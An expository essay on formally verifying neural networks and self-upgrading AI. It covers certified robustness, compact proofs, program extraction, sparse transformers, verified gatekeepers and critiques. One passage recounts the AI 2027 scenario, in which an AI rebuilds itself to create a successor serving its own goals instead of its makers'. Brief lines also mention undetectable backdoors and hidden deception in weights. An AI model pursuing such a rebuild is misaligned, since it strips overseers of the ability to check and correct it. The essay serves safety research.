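In the vision transformer test, an image consists of 3,072 numbers and ε is 1/255, one step on the usual scale of brightness. If each number can go up a step, go down a step or stay the same, there are about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ possible images. They all look the same to a person, and there are too many to test individually. The proof shows that the label stays the same for all of them, but not that the label is right. It also doesn't apply to a new photograph of the same object from another angle.

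Correctness is harder to guarantee over larger neighborhoods, even for networks trained to be easier to verify. In one of the competition's tests, a network trained for an ε of 2/255 classified 83.5% of images correctly, and the verifier could prove that 66.0% would stay correct after any permitted change. For a network of the same design trained for an ε of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

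The aircraft requirements cover much more varied situations. Engineers can write these requirements because the networks have only five inputs, such as the other aircraft's distance and direction, which they can use to specify when a warning is needed. A language model's input is text, and nobody knows how to describe, in terms of tokens, all the texts that call for a particular conclusion.

One test in the competition is more relevant to honesty. It uses two networks of about 4,000 weights each, one of which recognizes when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. A separate language model turns each question and several rewordings of it into lists of 30 numbers. The verifier then draws the smallest box around these lists and tries to prove that the network recognizes every point inside it. Across the two networks, the best tools proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in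 the other 662.

Some of those counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence, and the network may misclassify a rewording that falls outside the box. More importantly, a proof shows only that the small network recognizes the question. Whether the chatbot discloses that it is a machine depends on a much larger network that nobody has verified. A general proof of honesty would need a specification that relates a model's statements to its internal conclusions, and a proof of sound reasoning would need a definition of better reasoning, which nobody has managed to write.

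### Shorter proofs from understanding

Bound propagation works without knowledge of how a network solves its task. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights what procedure it has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to shorten proofs by first understanding the network in this way.

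Researchers trained 151 very small transformers, each with only 8,320 weights by my count, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models learned a simple procedure in which each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, and the model copies whichever number gets the most attention. If the numbers are 41, 40, 40 and 40, about 53% of the attention goes to 41, so the model answers 41.

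The goal was to prove a minimum accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs, not just those near a particular input. The table gives averages for several kinds of proof.

| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the pattern of attention to group inputs | About 2 million | 70.2% |
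| Also simplify another part of the model, with a crude limit on the error | About 2 million | 0.0003% |

The second method relies on a proof that if a model is right on certain simpler inputs, it must also be right on the more complicated ones. This reduces the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the proven accuracy by less than five percentage points. With ten numbers instead of four, there would be 69 billion times as many possible inputs, but the second method would take only about six times as much work. Understanding a model can therefore turn exponential growth in the work into growth by a fixed power, as well as lower the constant c in T = c × Sᵏ / V.

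The last row of the table shows where the approach broke down. To shorten a proof further, Gross and colleagues replaced parts of the model with simpler approximations. Each approximation had a small error, but they didn't know how the errors combined, so they had to assume the worst case. Suppose a calculation adds up 32 errors of 0.01 each. If their signs are random, the total is usually around 0.06, but the worst case is 0.32. If this happens at four steps in a row, the worst-case error is about a thousand times larger than the usual one. Bound propagation gets loose for much the same reason.

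Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate. If so, better interpretability wouldn't fully solve the problem, because there would be no such explanation to find. They suggest settling for arguments about what typically happens, which would lack the certainty of a proof.

### Does understanding scale?

*Compact Proofs* studied a one-layer model on a toy task. GPT-2 has about 15,000 times as many weights and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens instead of 64. The work in the second method grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, and for GPT-2 that cube alone is about 127 trillion.

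*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does cover GPT-2, but with a more modest goal. It tries to show that a finding about a model's behavior on one input also holds for nearby inputs. For GPT-2, it examined whether the predicted next token would stay the same if the numbers representing the text shifted slightly.

The method multiplies its estimate of the possible error by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, some certificates were wrong. A factor of 2 removed these but reduced the share of cases certified at one distance from 54% to 40%. The larger factor was tested on only 150 different inputs, across GPT-2 and a smaller model. By the rule of three, finding no errors in 150 inputs rules out only error rates above about 2%, and the search may have missed some errors. These certificates are therefore closer to well-tested estimates than to proofs.

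There is still little evidence that understanding scales to larger models. One proof covers all inputs for a tiny model whose procedure people could describe in a sentence, but the work on GPT-2 covers only small neighborhoods and relies partly on sampling. Cryptographic theory also allows for deliberate flaws in a network's weights that no efficient test can reveal.

Compact proofs do have two features that would suit a self-upgrading system. First, the explanation they rely on doesn't have to come from a trusted source. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs for judging any explanation of how a network works, because faithful explanations lead to shorter proofs and stronger guarantees. An AI could propose an explanation of its successor, and if the explanation were wrong, the guarantee would be weak but still true.

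The second feature is that part of the proof can be reused after retraining, which otherwise requires a complete new check. Each of Gross and colleagues' methods combines a general argument, proved once for all possible weights, with a calculation on a particular model's weights. They worked out how one model solved the task, then applied the same methods to all 151 models. A retrained system would have to repeat only the calculation, provided that its new weights still solved the task in roughly the same way. An upgrade that found a better way of reasoning might not meet that condition, and somebody would then have to work out how it reasoned before a short proof was possible.

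## Would an advanced AI rebuild itself so that it can be checked?

A system that can redesign itself might avoid the difficulty of verifying learned weights by no longer running on them. Early writing on "seed AI", the first system in a chain of self-improvement, described a program designed by people that could read its own source code and improve it without changing its goals, so this difficulty was not expected to arise. Today's leading systems are trained instead. Their source code describes how to train and run a network, and nearly everything they have learned is in the weights. To improve itself as a seed AI was supposed to, such a system would first have to turn its learned skills into code.

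Rebuilding could greatly reduce the work of checking upgrades. A retrained network usually needs a complete new check, but engineers can keep their proofs about any part of a program that an upgrade leaves alone. A rebuilt system might therefore check only what had changed, so the work would grow more slowly as the system got larger. If Omohundro is right that a rational system will protect its goals through every upgrade, it would have its own reason to rebuild itself this way.

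### Learning with networks, running code

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose using neural networks to discover knowledge and algorithms, then having AI rewrite these as ordinary software. Each program would come with a proof that it meets its specification, and secure hardware would run only programs that have such a proof. They expect that the most powerful systems in use will generally not be neural networks, but acknowledge that this view is controversial.

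They argue that networks succeed because of how they learn. A small change to a weight makes a small change to the output, so training can improve a network step by step. A search through all possible Python programs has no such guidance. Once training ends, the network is just one of many ways to do a lot of arithmetic in parallel. They therefore expect verified software that does the same job to run about as fast, or perhaps faster.

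A network might itself write code for what it has learned, much as a physicist who can judge where a ball will land can also write down the equation for its path. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that this may take an AI at least as capable as people, and some researchers think that by then it would be too late to make AI safe. Alternatively, a second AI could read the network's weights and work out what the network has learned.

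In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks can export a larger share of their knowledge as code. Cats can't write programs, but people can turn a modest part of what they know into code. Even if he is right, the amount of knowledge that a network can't export may keep growing. Suppose a system exports 20% of its 100 skills, and its successor exports 60% of its 1,000. The share triples, but the number of skills that exist only in the weights rises from 80 to 400.

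*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, includes such a rebuild in one of its two endings. An AI called Agent-4 figures out how its own circuits work and converts them into better code, to build a more capable successor that serves Agent-4's goals instead of its makers'. The scenario is fiction, not evidence that a rebuild is feasible, but it raises the possibility that an AI could make its successor easier for itself to check without helping people to check it.

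### Programs extracted from small networks

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, built a system called MIPS that turns a trained network into a Python program automatically. They used recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a few numbers as memory. MIPS works in four steps:

1. It looks for the smallest network that performs the task perfectly.
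2. It rewrites the weights in a simpler form that leaves the network's behavior unchanged.
3. It groups the values that the memory takes, and tries to match the groups to bits or whole numbers.
4. It searches for short formulas that reproduce how the memory and the output change with each item.

One network had learned to add binary numbers. Its memory states fell into four groups, which MIPS matched to two bits, the current digit of the answer and the digit to carry. At each position, the resulting program takes the two input digits and the carry, writes 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and carries 1 if at least two are. This is the standard method, though nobody had programmed it into the network. Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, including numbers outside the test set, but they had to do this step by hand.

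MIPS extracted a perfectly accurate program for 32 of 62 tasks. It failed to do so for the other 30, which included simple tasks such as finding the largest number so far. Some networks stored information as continuous quantities, which MIPS can't represent, and in others noise put a few wrong entries into the table from which it derives its formulas. The researchers had already dropped every task that a network failed to learn perfectly, so the success rate of about half applies only to small networks that make no errors on their tasks.

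GPT-4 Turbo, given only example inputs and outputs, wrote correct programs for 30 of the tasks. MIPS had failed on 11 of these, so the two methods together solved 43. A system rebuilding itself could therefore try writing a program for a skill from scratch whenever it couldn't extract one.

Without its simplification step, MIPS produced a correct program full of unexplained constants, such as 198 and 483, for a network that adds the last five numbers in a list. With the step, the program stored the last five numbers and added them, which is much easier to understand and prove correct.

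Once a program extracted from a network replaces that network, only the program runs. A proof can therefore cover the program alone, without showing that it matches the network, and tests can estimate whether the system has lost any ability.

### Networks trained to be readable

A network could also be trained to be easier to read from the start. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes small language models that OpenAI trained on Python code with most of their weights fixed at zero. In the sparsest, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit has few connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread one idea across many units.

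The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each requiring the model to choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its average error below a set level, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The circuits that remained were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well.

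They then chose three circuits that looked simple and studied them by hand, spending about a day on each. One circuit, which has only nine connections, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One of its units detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and a later part of the model copies that information to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a list within a list. Suppose the cutoff is 0.15. In ten tokens of text, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the circuit gets both cases right. But in 20 tokens, two brackets average only 0.1, and the circuit closes one. The researchers predicted from the circuit that long lists would cause errors in the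 model, and they did, as they also did in dense models of similar ability.

This example is encouraging for a system that rebuilds itself. Reading the circuit revealed a fault that ordinary tests on short lists would miss, and a programmer who saw the average would replace it with a counter. But a faithful translation into code would have kept the fault, so a rebuild also needs a person or a specification to determine which learned behaviors are mistakes.

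Gao and colleagues report that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. They consider the method infeasible for the most capable models, and had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. But when the number of nonzero weights stayed the same, models with more total weights were both more capable and easier to read.

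Gao and colleagues also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, the dense model became much more likely to use the other type. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that a system could keep its efficient dense network and use a sparse model to study selected behaviors, such as deception.

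A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines OpenAI's sparse coding model and two small models trained on stories, one sparse and one dense, with an ordinary 70-million-weight model for comparison. Many of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, unlike those in the dense ones. Explaining each weight is only a first step, just as a reader can understand every line of a long program and still miss how two distant parts interact.

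### Reasons not to rebuild

Tegmark and Omohundro expect code extracted from a network to run as fast as the network. This is compatible with the 100-fold increase in compute for OpenAI's sparse models, because those models are still networks and need the extra compute for readability throughout training and use. Code can run efficiently wherever somebody manages to extract it. The binary adder, though tiny, surely runs faster than the network it came from. We don't yet know how much of a capable system's skill can be extracted as code.

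A Python program could reproduce an entire neural network by listing every weight and the arithmetic that combines them, but proving anything about that program would be as hard as proving it about the network. A rewrite helps only if the code has structure that a proof can use. Factual knowledge often has such structure. For example, a network's knowledge of capital cities could become a table that might be long, but that anyone could check line by line.

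Judgment is a harder case. Suppose a doctor's diagnosis depends on thousands of faint cues, each of which shifts the odds slightly and matters more in some patients than in others. A program that diagnosed equally well might need every cue and the strength of every combination, which would make it, in effect, a neural network. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". If so, even a more intelligent system could not find a short description, because none would exist.

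Competition also discourages a rebuild. At the costs Gao and colleagues report, a company that could train a dense model for $10 million would have to spend $1 billion to $10 billion on an equally capable sparse one, and then pay at least 100 times as much to run it. A rival that kept its dense model could spend the difference on making it more capable. An AI competing with other AIs would face the same choice. Tegmark and Omohundro want a global standard under which powerful hardware runs only proved code, so that nobody could gain by skipping the proofs. This would work only if nearly every maker of such hardware complied.

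Even if the system rebuilt itself completely, it would still lack a full specification of good reasoning, although reviewers could at least read how it weighs evidence.

These objections apply least to parts that already have clear specifications, such as memory, permissions, arithmetic and the proof checker. A cautious system would probably rebuild those first and leave its judgment in the weights. That requires much less self-understanding than rebuilding the whole system, and it gets easier every year as proofs take less work to produce.

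### A verified gatekeeper

Verified software can also restrict what a network does without replacing any of it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI satisfies the specification within that model, or puts a bound on the probability that it fails to. Tegmark and Omohundro co-authored the paper, but it describes replacing networks with code as only a "complementary approach". The AI can remain unreadable as long as the verifier can check what it does.

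Suppose an AI runs a chemical reactor that must stay below 50 °C. According to the world model, the temperature can rise by at most 2 °C a minute, and a simple backup controller can stop any rise within two minutes. A gatekeeper checks the temperature every minute. If it is below 44 °C, the AI can safely stay in control for another minute, because even the worst action leaves the reactor below 46 °C, and the backup can then keep it below 50 °C. At 44 °C or above, the gatekeeper hands control to the backup.

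The proof for this gatekeeper, like a proof about the guarded deletion routine, doesn't involve the AI's weights, so it would still hold if the AI retrained itself every night or grew a thousandfold. For requirements of this kind, the amount of work needed to check them doesn't depend on the AI's size. But the gatekeeper sometimes interrupts good decisions, and it doesn't guarantee that the AI runs the reactor well.

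The guarantee is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for the case where the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. A proof that covers n steps then gives a probability of safety of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in 10,000, this is about 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000. They therefore suggest approving an AI for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down.

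### Dickson's critique and the replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that such schemes can't deliver strong guarantees against the most serious threats in the near term, because proofs apply to symbols rather than to the physical world. Engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but that check didn't cover parachutes, winds or faulty transistors. Dickson cites estimates that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would raise the success rate only from 50% to about 60%.

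He also doubts that anyone could build the models. To prove that a new virus is harmless, he argues, researchers would have to simulate years of its activity inside a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers would also need detailed measurements of the body's initial state. Mapping about a millionth of a human brain took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

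A commenter on Dickson's post objects that nobody had proposed this simulation. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest machines that provably can't make certain listed pathogens, which requires checking sequences against a list rather than modeling the body. This narrower guarantee is far more practical, but it misses any dangerous sequence that isn't on the list and doesn't resemble one that is. Dickson's objection therefore still applies to a promise to prevent harm in general.

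*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by a co-author of the proposal, accepts that every guarantee is about a model but argues that a model can be cautious without being exact. The reactor model only sets a limit on how fast the temperature can rise, rather than predicting the temperature, and that limit can be true even if nobody knows the state of every molecule. Sensors can also check the model against events as they happen and switch to the backup when the two disagree. The post adds that many guarantees would be bounds, such as at most a 1% chance of failure, whereas Dickson mainly criticizes claims of absolute certainty. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), a researcher who likes formal verification, also complains in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that many papers substantially overclaim.

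A cautious model works well for a reactor because physics limits how fast the reactor can heat up. We know of no comparable limit on what a reader might do after an AI gives advice. A model cautious enough to cover everything a reader might do would rule out nearly all advice.

In response to this kind of worry, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI can be dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would require an accurate model of the world. If such a model is possible, people could use one too. But the AI's model might exist only in its weights, in a form that nobody can audit, and an AI that doesn't understand the world well can still cause harm by accident.

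Much of what a self-upgrading system needs to prove is about software, so Dickson's objection doesn't apply to it. For example, whether every deletion goes through a guarded routine depends on code and a processor, and engineers can model both precisely. His objection is strongest when a requirement refers to people, as most definitions of harm do.

### What Keystone would protect

Keystone is Donaldson's project to verify the software that runs language models, the layer between the hardware and the weights. This software saves time by processing several users' requests together, storing each conversation's memory in scattered blocks, and reusing earlier work when two requests begin with the same text. The team plans to prove that these shortcuts never change what the model computes, but the project started in 2026 and has only plans so far.

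Each shortcut can introduce mistakes. If the software confused two blocks of memory, part of one customer's conversation could affect another customer's answer. Donaldson is also concerned about attacks that make the service unavailable, since businesses and governments now depend on it. A proof could rule out such faults, within its assumptions about the hardware. But preventing an overload would need a separate requirement, because the definition of a transformer doesn't include speed.

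Verified software of this kind would also make tests of an upgrade more reliable. If the software in the test laboratory and the software in the public service compute the same function, a bug in one of them can't make the model behave differently in the two places. The operator would still need to check separately that both had loaded the same weights.

Verified software will still reproduce any faults in the weights, including a hidden tendency to deceive. But the proof can cover every possible set of weights for a given network design, so it would remain valid after any amount of retraining. It would need new work only when an upgrade changed the design or the software that runs the network.
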